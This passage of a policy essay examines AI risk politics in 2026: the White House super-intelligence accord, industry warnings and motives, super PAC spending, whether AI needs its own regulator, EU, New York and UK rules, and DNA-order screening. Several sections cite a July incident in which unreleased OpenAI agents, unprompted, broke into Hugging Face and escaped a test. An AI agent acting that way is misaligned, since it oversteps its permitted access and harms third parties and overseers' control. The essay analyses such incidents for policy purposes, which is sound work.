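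Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, as Alberto notes. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A slowdown on Musk's terms would have done little to prevent the July attack, which came from agents that OpenAI had not released.

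Trump answered on Monday 14 September with a series of posts calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever asked for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance made his remark about the Trojan horse the same day. Both men had noticed that AI executives were asking for regulation, but they drew opposite conclusions. Rules that would bankrupt the companies cannot also be a trick to enrich them, unless they ruin some companies and protect others, and neither man said which companies those would be.

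Trump telephoned while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles that day, and assured the audience over the loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over", Basu reports. Yet he also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The administration had evidently taken some of the danger seriously.

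On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of all this. The accord is not a law. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into laws as the technology evolves.

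The signatories included Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Since both Amodei and Huang signed the accord, it probably asked for little that either opposed. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

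### Do the warnings sell AI?

The warnings were poor advertising to the general public, and a company that only wanted people to like AI would be unlikely to warn that it might kill them. Share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, because slower construction would mean fewer orders for chips and building materials. By election day in November, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the exit poll in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Much of this hostility was about electricity bills and jobs, so the fear of extinction can't explain all of it.

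Appealing to job applicants is a more plausible commercial benefit than hype. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice. He asks new employees to mention that practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top". It may make the whole industry safer, as he hopes, but it also means that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire scarce researchers. He says some customers respond in a similar way.

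People can also advertise AI's power without mentioning danger. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Crowell & Moring cites a poll in which 53% preferred the old term and 9% the new one.

### Who would benefit from the rules?

A large company that wanted to use safety law against its competitors would probably ask for one national law that overrides stricter state laws, protection from lawsuits for companies that comply, and duties that newcomers can't afford. Amodei rejects the first two in his November essay. In passages quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that in most areas states should be free to go further than any federal law, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Those positions would expose Anthropic to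 more rules and lawsuits, so they count against the charge of regulatory capture.

Amodei's call for limits on the pace of progress is harder to defend against the charge of self-interest. In his September essay he wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A simple example shows why competitors might object. Suppose models improve by 20 points a year on some test and the leading company is 10 points ahead, a six-month lead. If a law halves everyone's pace, the leader stays 10 points ahead, but the followers now need a year to gain those 10 points. If the law halves only the leader's pace, the followers catch up in a year. Amodei wants limits for frontier companies generally, which is closer to the first case, where the leader keeps its lead.

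The proposal could still be right, because if the danger is real, a common limit may be the only kind the leading companies would accept. But competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly would ordinarily be breaking competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination, and that the accord may raise the same concern because its signatories promise to meet regularly and set standards. A version of the capture charge has also come from China, where, Alberto notes, the newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold the country back through "regulatory monopolies".

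The companies' record on legislation doesn't show a united industry seeking strict rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it qualified support. Both later backed two California bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Crowell & Moring, new California laws signed in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors.

Such a process puts the first burden on auditors instead of developers. It also addresses a weakness of the accord, which let a company choose a lenient auditor. But it could still help large companies. If few auditors qualify, they may charge prices that only rich developers can afford, and an auditor who depends on two or three big clients has a reason to keep them happy. OpenAI and Anthropic might back the process because it is useful and costs them little, or because they expect to meet its requirements more easily than newcomers can. Evidence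 about prices and failed audits would help show which explanation is right, but the process is too new to have produced much.

Small companies are largely exempt from the direct costs of SB 53. For a developer at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the imaginary $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue. Thresholds protect small companies less from indirect effects, such as the loss of open models that Fei-Fei Li feared from SB 1047. Voluntary standards could also reach small companies. The accord is meant for companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them, and far more companies deploy models than train them. If business customers began to insist on accord-style audits, a small supplier might have to pay for one even if no law required it.

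A rule can also fail because large companies can easily satisfy it on paper. thezvi, who wants stricter regulation than Amodei does, argues that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and uses another for its real decisions. He also doubts that the embedded evaluators, who have now begun work at Anthropic, are getting the full access Amodei promised, because companies have trade secrets to protect. On this view, rules that change nothing at the largest developers are a greater danger of capture than rules that crush start-ups.

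### Two networks of donors

The AI industry's political money went to two opposing networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections but cannot give money to candidates. If the whole industry wanted regulation to protect itself from competition, it would be expected to spend that money supporting candidates who favour regulation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
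|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
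| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The figures in the table come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Stan, NDTV Profit and Sledge, 2026), and other counts differ. One tracker found that AI super PACs spent $79 million in House and Senate races, well below the table's combined total. The donor lists are also incomplete. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

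Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and reported that it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Public First started months later to oppose it. The two groups took opposite sides in a June 2026 Democratic primary in New York over Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future's 41 victories are less impressive than they look, because it spent much of its money on safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The money also didn't reliably win agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. But Congress can block a bill more easily than pass one,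 so a network that wants little regulation can succeed with fewer allies.

Among OpenAI's leaders, Altman endorsed a slower pace, while Brockman was among the largest donors to the network that wants light regulation. After the New York primary, employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave a total of $116 million to political causes, mainly to Republicans. So Sacks is right that the warnings have organised money behind them, but so does the resistance to regulation, and rich technologists supply much of the money on both sides.

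### What a motive can show

A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the next AI models will be very dangerous. She believes that a company about to sell shares would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because a warning is good publicity. If the company issues one, her estimate should rise only to about 14% (0.09 divided by 0.09 + 0.54). She also believes that a particular researcher would resign in protest and give up his shares 20% of the time if the danger were real, and 2% of the time if it weren't. If he does so, and the company has issued no warning, her estimate should rise from 10% to about 53%.

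The second calculation works only if she had that researcher in mind beforehand. AI companies employ thousands of people, and at a rate of 2% some of them would resign in alarm even if nothing were wrong. Coxon's resignation is therefore weaker evidence than his lost shares suggest. A confidential survey of staff would be more informative, because it could show how many people in similar jobs share his fear.

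At worst, a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real. The listener should then ignore it and keep her estimate at 10%, rather than lower it, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety. Those who say that Amodei profits from alarm have given her a reason to disregard him, but not to think AI is safe. Likewise, a chip seller would call the risks overblown in either case, so Huang's reassurance should hardly change her estimate.

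Tobacco is the standard example of an industry denying a risk out of self-interest. In 1954 the big American cigarette companies published a newspaper statement that questioned the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer and promised to pay for research. The public had good reason to distrust them. But researchers showed that cigarettes cause cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers, not by pointing to the companies' motive. Cigarettes were just as deadly in 2009, when Philip Morris supported regulation that suited its business.

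Unlike the cigarette makers of 1954, many AI executives say that their own product is dangerous. People who compare today's sceptics with the tobacco industry also have to allow for the fact that doctors could count cancer patients by 1954, whereas AI has caused no extinctions to count. Motives therefore matter more in arguments about AI's long-term risk, because less can be checked.

Several claims from September can be checked. Outside investigators read transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, so nobody has to rely on Amodei's account of it. His statement that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer has less support, since Epoch AI saw no clear acceleration in its index that month. Trump's claim of a conspiracy would need evidence of coordination, such as messages or payments, and similar warnings from several people within a week are not enough.

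Other claims still depend on trust, such as Coxon's report of what executives say in private and Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Evaluators with real access to the models could test whether agents are approaching that ability. By September 2027 the 12 months will have passed, and Amodei's forecast will be easier to judge.

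## Should AI be a separate policy concern at all?

A government that sees some danger in AI has to decide who should deal with it. It could pass laws about AI and set up a regulator to enforce them, or it could leave the work to the authorities that already oversee medicines, banks, computer networks and dangerous viruses. Someone who prefers the second option may be very worried about AI but thinks that "AI" is a bad category for policy.

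### The law of the horse

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, an American appeals judge, told a conference on internet law that its subject did not deserve a course of its own. Courts had decided many cases about horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses, but he said a course on "the law of the horse" would be shallow. Students would understand those cases better if they learned the general law of contracts, property and injuries.

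The same reasoning applies to much of what people fear from AI. A swindler who imitates a voice with AI commits fraud. An employer that turns women away breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a program made the choice, and a company that sells a carelessly designed chatbot may be liable for negligence. The law professor Paul Ohm, writing in Jotwell in June 2026, thinks that society can control AI "through normal order", and that people who call it unprecedented have the burden of proving it. He also adopts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety laws for artificial general intelligence would be premature. On this view, a law written now for a future superintelligence would probably address the wrong problems, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have usefully prepared for electricity. Ohm does not extend this objection to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

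Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, answered Easterbrook in 1999. He argued that studying the internet did offer general lessons, because software design limits what people can do, much as a law does, and legislators can influence that design. The equivalent for AI would be how a developer trains a model and which safeguards it adds.

General law also acts mostly after the damage is done, through lawsuits and prosecutions, and this works badly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Consider a hypothetical company worth $50 billion that runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and the fear of lawsuits gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Existing law may therefore be adequate for a biased hiring tool but still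 give companies far too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

### What would an AI law cover?

A law about AI has to define AI. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That covers a chatbot, a spam filter and a program that reads X-rays, which pose very different risks. Guidance from the European Commission in February 2025 excludes very simple prediction methods, but a crude formula that helps a judge decide who stays in jail can do more harm than a sophisticated system that recommends films.

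Laws on frontier models mostly avoid the problem by covering only models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. This threshold is easy to apply and affects only a few companies, but it misses some dangerous systems. The drug-design tool that produced thousands of candidate chemical weapons in 2022 needed far less computing power than a large language model.

AI is hard to define, but that doesn't rule out regulating it. Drug regulators have long argued over whether particular vitamins or herbal remedies count as medicines, and they still regulate medicines. The difficulty is a reason against applying a single set of strict rules to everything that meets the definition. A legislature worried about AI agents escaping their developers' control can write a law about that without deciding whether a spam filter is intelligent.

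### Regulating the use or the model

Another reason to leave AI to existing authorities is that it usually causes harm when someone puts it to a particular use. A language model, for example, doesn't misdiagnose patients until a hospital relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and add that regulation already slows the riskiest uses, for example when the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers that halt it automatically, without needing a law on algorithms in general.

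Illinois has used this approach for therapy. Since August 2025 it has barred companies from offering therapy by AI but has let licensed therapists use AI for paperwork. The state department that licenses professionals enforces the rule, which makes sense because it knows more about bad therapy than computer scientists do.

This works less well when many products depend on the same model. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice whenever a request contains a certain odd phrase, and a hospital, a bank and a railway have each bought software built on it. Three regulators would have to discover the fault separately, and possibly none of them could make the developer fix it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by British MPs and peers from several parties, describes a similar weakness in British law. It says developers have far too much freedom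 to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to spot the risks. The committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block their release.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, was more confident in its powers. It told the same committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. An agency has some interest in saying its own powers are enough. But privacy law already binds anyone who handles personal data, including a developer that trains a model on it, so this regulator has less reason than most to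 want a new law.

The July attack on Hugging Face is much harder to address by regulating only how AI is used, because there was not yet any product for a medical or financial regulator to inspect. Only the developer could decide how to train and confine those agents and how closely to watch them. The developer alone also decides whether to publish a model's parameters.

### Old dangers under new names

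A government could still regulate AI developers without making AI a separate policy area, by giving the job to the officials who already handle each danger. Biosecurity officials would deal with AI that helps to design viruses, and cybersecurity officials with AI that breaks into computers.

The Breakthrough Journal essay leans this way. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, and they claim no expertise in AI. In their experience, the necessary measures are usually more readily available and less sweeping than either the alarmists or their critics suppose. They compare the tests in which AI agents misbehaved to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find where it fails. They also say that no commercially released model with reasonable safeguards has shown clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, and that worry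 about misalignment has taken time from the more obvious danger of misuse.

They go further and call the concept of misalignment incoherent. People call a model misaligned both when it obeys an instruction to make a biological weapon and when it disobeys by hacking a website to solve a problem. The concept also seems to depend on the assumption that all humans want the same thing, although armies are building autonomous weapons to kill people.

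The writers are right that people use the word loosely. But the contradiction disappears if obeying an instruction to kill counts as misuse and only the unrequested hacking counts as misalignment. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so one can call them misaligned without settling what humanity wants. The comparison with test flights also supports more regulation than the writers may intend, because aviation authorities keep prototype aircraft that are likely to fail away from towns.

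*Converging Risks*, a May 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists that grew out of meetings with the Future of Life Institute, calls AI "no longer a standalone technology policy issue" because it is becoming part of biological research, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decisions. A sceptic could conclude that each field should handle its own AI risks. But the report also covers how risks in these fields interact. If an AI-assisted cyberattack disabled a nuclear early-warning system, the cybersecurity agency and the nuclear command would each understand only part of the emergency.

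In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their systems. Adding a clause is probably quicker than drafting an AI bill. But powers that broad amount to AI regulation whatever the bill is called, and Parliament would consider them as one clause in a bill about cybersecurity.

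None of these fields clearly covers loss of control. Biosecurity officials can respond to a dangerous virus no matter who or what designed it, but it is less clear who should respond when an AI agent escapes from a test. Laws against hacking generally apply to a person who knowingly gains access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have been able to sue for negligence, but a lawsuit would not have made OpenAI watch its agents more closely beforehand. A cybersecurity agency could require closer monitoring, but it would need staff who understand how developers train and monitor agents, and those staff would in effect be an AI department.

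### The argument from human failings

Some sceptics think that AI needs little attention of its own because the real trouble is people. The roboticist Noel Sharkey blames many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary human limits, such as ignorance, bias, forgetfulness, selfishness and recklessness, including those of whole organisations. A designer may fail to foresee how a product will behave, a user may trust it too much, and a regulator may favour one group over another. They reconstruct the argument in five steps:

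1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by correcting the relevant failings.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to correct these failings even if AI poses no existential risk.
5. If people can reduce the risk by correcting failings that they should correct anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

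It follows from the third, fourth and fifth steps that such scenarios need few resources of their own.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the fifth step. A good independent reason to make people more careful doesn't show that general carefulness will be enough. We may also be unable to tell which failings matter unless we study the scenarios. For example, OpenAI missed the early signs of the July attack. Better communication between its teams would have helped, and so would a clear idea of what agents might do if they could talk to one another.

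The first step may not be true of every risk. Several research groups could each publish harmless results that become dangerous in combination, although no one had behaved badly. AI systems might also do part of the research, so that no human decision was clearly to blame.

A defender can answer that it is careless to combine results without thinking about the danger, or to delegate research to a machine. That seems reasonable, but if the defender treats every counterexample this way, any harm from any technology will involve a human failing once someone traces the decisions back far enough. The argument's first step is then trivially true, and its practical advice, to prevent disasters by avoiding the mistakes that lead to them, is no use to a minister. To give useful advice, the defender has to name particular failings and remedies, and that may require the research into takeover scenarios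 that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Swoboda and colleagues add that mistakes with AI may be harder to correct than mistakes with other technologies, because if a superintelligence is dangerous, humanity may get only one chance to handle it correctly. They also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both leading experts, yet their views of AI risk differ so much that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. Perhaps, then, governments need the more drastic measures that the argument was meant to avoid. But fallible people would also have to design and enforce a ban, so this last point supports such measures less than it seems to.

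The argument still supports a modest claim, which Swoboda and colleagues accept, that correcting familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI. This is a good reason to fund ordinary safety work, but not a reason to do only that.

### What governments have done

The EU's AI Act regulates both uses and models. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Every such developer must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report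 serious incidents. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a research model like the one behind the July break-in.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates only large developers of frontier models. Like California's SB 53, it requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report, while California allows 15 days. It sets up an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. A government can therefore pass a law specific to AI without creating a new agency.

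Britain has no general AI law. ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reported that a 2020 inquiry into standards in public life had concluded that the country did not need an AI regulator and that each existing regulator should adapt to AI in its own sector. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, still defended this approach in a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and balance them against their duties to promote growth and innovation. Lord Holmes, a fellow Conservative who had called the debate, disagrees, writing in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) that a "wait and see, voluntary, partial domain-specific approach can no longer be accepted."

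At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none is dedicated to it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators asked Parliament in February 2026 for more money and closer cooperation, and warned that legal powers alone would not be enough. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and AI companies can pay them far more than a regulator can. It would be wasteful for the regulators to compete with each other for these people. But one team of testers could advise every regulator, so sharing expertise doesn't necessarily require a single AI regulator. The AI Security Institute could be that team, but it has no legal powers, and developers deal with it voluntarily.

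In 2024 the UK government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced the bill (Rijo 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). Two parliamentary committees have since proposed their own versions. The human rights committee wants a single AI regulator and a law that covers everything from hiring software to superintelligence. The law would impose few formalities on using AI to plan a party, require advance approval for high-risk systems, and ban the development of very powerful systems that could escape human control. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee cited the July break-in as an example of AI overriding its instructions.

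The House of Commons business committee followed in November with a narrower plan. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the ten weaknesses the committee found, including poor controls on training and containment, no duty to report near misses, and too little protection for whistleblowers. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met it. Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

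| | Who has duties | Tests before release | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | According to the developer's own published plan | Fines |
| UK at present | Mainly organisations that use AI | Voluntary | No power to block its release |
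| Human rights committee's plan | Everyone from designer to user | Compulsory for powerful models | A regulator could block or withdraw it |
| Business committee's plan | Developers, from training onwards | Compulsory, with independent checks | A regulator could also pause training |

The business committee's plan answers the objections to AI-specific policy better than the human rights committee's does. The human rights committee's single regulator for all of AI would have to understand job interviews, policing and the containment of rogue agents, and this variety is what makes AI hard to define in law. The business committee's narrower regulator would deal with developers and leave most uses to the agencies that know them. But it would do little for the people the human rights committee mainly had in mind, such as a woman rejected for a job by a biased program, who may not know that a program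 was involved.

British ministers have moved some way towards both committees' positions. Two days after the first report, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson as saying, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models. These are requests, so for the moment a developer that refuses breaks no law. Still, creating the cabinet committee is a clear decision to treat AI as a separate policy concern.

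### An entry in the risk register

A government that doesn't want to create an AI regulator or rely entirely on existing regulators can add AI to its national risk register. The register lists emergencies the state prepares for, with estimates of how likely and how harmful each would be. An entry restricts nobody, but a particular department usually has to write a plan for it. Britain's 2023 register described AI as a chronic risk, a lasting problem that can make other emergencies more likely or worse. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate analysis.

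This treatment suits anyone who thinks that AI mostly aggravates known dangers. It also works well for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the country should be prepared for such an attack within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Officials have planned for cyberattacks on power stations before, and the 2023 register's likelihood estimates for deliberate attacks also cover two years.

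The register is less suitable for the worst cases. It used a five-year period for accidents. If the risk is spread evenly to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 2.1% for an AI catastrophe is about 0.13% over five years, and the AI experts' 12% is about 0.8%. These figures would be in the lowest and second-lowest of the register's five likelihood bands. The highest band for deaths began at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 1,100 people. An official who compared only the scores would rank the AI catastrophe below many floods and storms, and would need a separate estimate of its scale to see the case for ranking it higher.

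## Can the same measures reduce AI risk and other risks?

One reply to sceptics of AI risk is that some measures that would limit the damage from AI would also limit the damage from ordinary terrorists, hackers or faulty equipment. A measure that lowers more than one kind of risk is called an overlapping mitigation. If it is worth adopting even with AI risk set at zero, people who fear AI and people who find the fear absurd can both vote for it, and officials may not have to decide how highly to rank an AI catastrophe. But sceptics can also use this reply to argue that governments don't need an AI policy to deal with AI.

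### Agreement without a shared theory

The philosopher John Rawls thought people with very different moral doctrines could accept the same principles of justice. He called this an overlapping consensus. Legal scholars have a similar idea, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without settling why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example of such an agreement.

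In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas proposed agreements of this kind between people who worked on present AI problems and people who worried about distant ones, two groups that seemed to be drifting apart. They think such an agreement makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and the theoretical dispute is unlikely to end soon. They suggest four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on hidden manipulation of citizens. One person may object to companies that manipulate people with their personal data today, while another fears that a future government could use the same techniques to make its values permanent. Both can support a law that requires anyone using these techniques to disclose it. Stix and Maas also cite Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes and has argued that preparing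 for them often brings benefits much sooner.

Their historical evidence is suggestive at best. In 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate about nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. But a few chosen examples can't show that unity produces influence, and both superpowers had their own reasons to avoid an expensive arms race.

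*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) applies the way companies manage risk to AI. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the day when its business model stops working, and its executives don't treat either job as a reason to dismiss the other. The executives place each risk on a chart by its likelihood and impact. On the paper's tentative chart for AI, discrimination is extremely likely, while extinction is unlikely but would have a greater impact. The company can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or end the activity that causes it. Similarly, a government could accept that AI might cause extinction and still decide to tolerate the risk for now, which is a clearer position than calling the risk a distraction.

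Not everyone is willing to use such a chart to find common ground. Sætra and Danaher quote Emily Bender's remark that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Some critics think that using the chart at all concedes too much, because it presents the choice of which risks to discuss as a neutral, technical matter. Sætra and Danaher still see a slim chance that the two sides could agree on a few policies, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

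### An invented budget

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government can spend $2 billion on one of two measures against an AI-assisted epidemic, and let p be the chance that the epidemic will occur if the government does neither. A laboratory network that detects epidemics early would save $4 billion by catching natural outbreaks and another $10 billion if the AI-assisted epidemic came, so its average saving is $4 billion + $10 billion × p. Stronger safeguards inside AI models would do nothing about natural outbreaks but would save $40 billion if the AI-assisted epidemic would otherwise come, so their average saving is $40 billion × p.

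| Chance of the AI threat (p) | Network: average saving minus cost | Safeguards: average saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 billion | −$2 billion |
| 1% | $2.1 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | $4 billion | $6 billion |

The network is worth buying at any value of p, but the safeguards are worth buying only if p is above 5%. They are worth more than the network only if p is above about 13%, where 40p equals 4 + 10p. An official who puts p at 10% and has only $2 billion should therefore choose the network, even though she thinks the safeguards are worth their price. With $4 billion, she should buy both. A colleague with $4 billion who puts p at 1% would buy only the network.

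An official who puts p at 20% would prefer the safeguards, and she gives up $2 billion in expected savings if she settles for the network. That is still worth accepting if a sceptic can block the safeguards. But once the network is funded, the two no longer agree, because she expects the safeguards to be worth $6 billion more than they cost, while the sceptic, who puts p at 1%, expects them to lose $1.6 billion.

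The measures may also affect each other. If the network would prevent a quarter of the damage the safeguards are meant to prevent, the safeguards would save only $30 billion × p and would break even at a p of about 6.7%.

But work on different risks doesn't always compete for the same money. Future of Life Institute (2018) argued that immediate and long-term AI safety were more like "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", because they attracted different people with different motives. If a new donor pays for the safeguards, nobody has to compare them with the network and only the 5% threshold matters, but a finance ministry can't count on finding such a donor.

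### Screening DNA orders

Biologists order custom-made DNA from synthesis companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that companies that screen their orders compare each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or reject the order. Screening applies whether the customer got the design from a chatbot or a published paper. It can stop a terrorist who has never used AI, or a legitimate laboratory about to make a serious mistake, so it is worth having whatever one concludes from the trial in which chatbots gave novices no clear help in the laboratory.

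People don't have to agree about superintelligence to support screening of synthetic DNA orders, and their reasons for supporting it have little in common. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory because AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Makers of synthetic DNA also signed. Gammack, an executive in that industry, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips the checks can win orders from one that carries them out. AEI, a think tank in Washington, defends universal screening as protection for American biotechnology.

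This is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind, but the agreement was unusually easy to reach. ChinaTalk points out that most of the cost falls on DNA companies, so the AI executives were mainly asking for rules on another industry. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists support from both parties and from industry among the sources of the policy's momentum, and regulatory capture among its dangers.

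American policy on DNA screening has changed repeatedly. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and under President Biden it made screening a condition of federal funding. An executive order withdrew that requirement in 2025 and left the next step uncertain, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the replacement that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to use certified suppliers for synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it. Those suppliers must check their customers and use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The policy takes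 full effect in October 2027.

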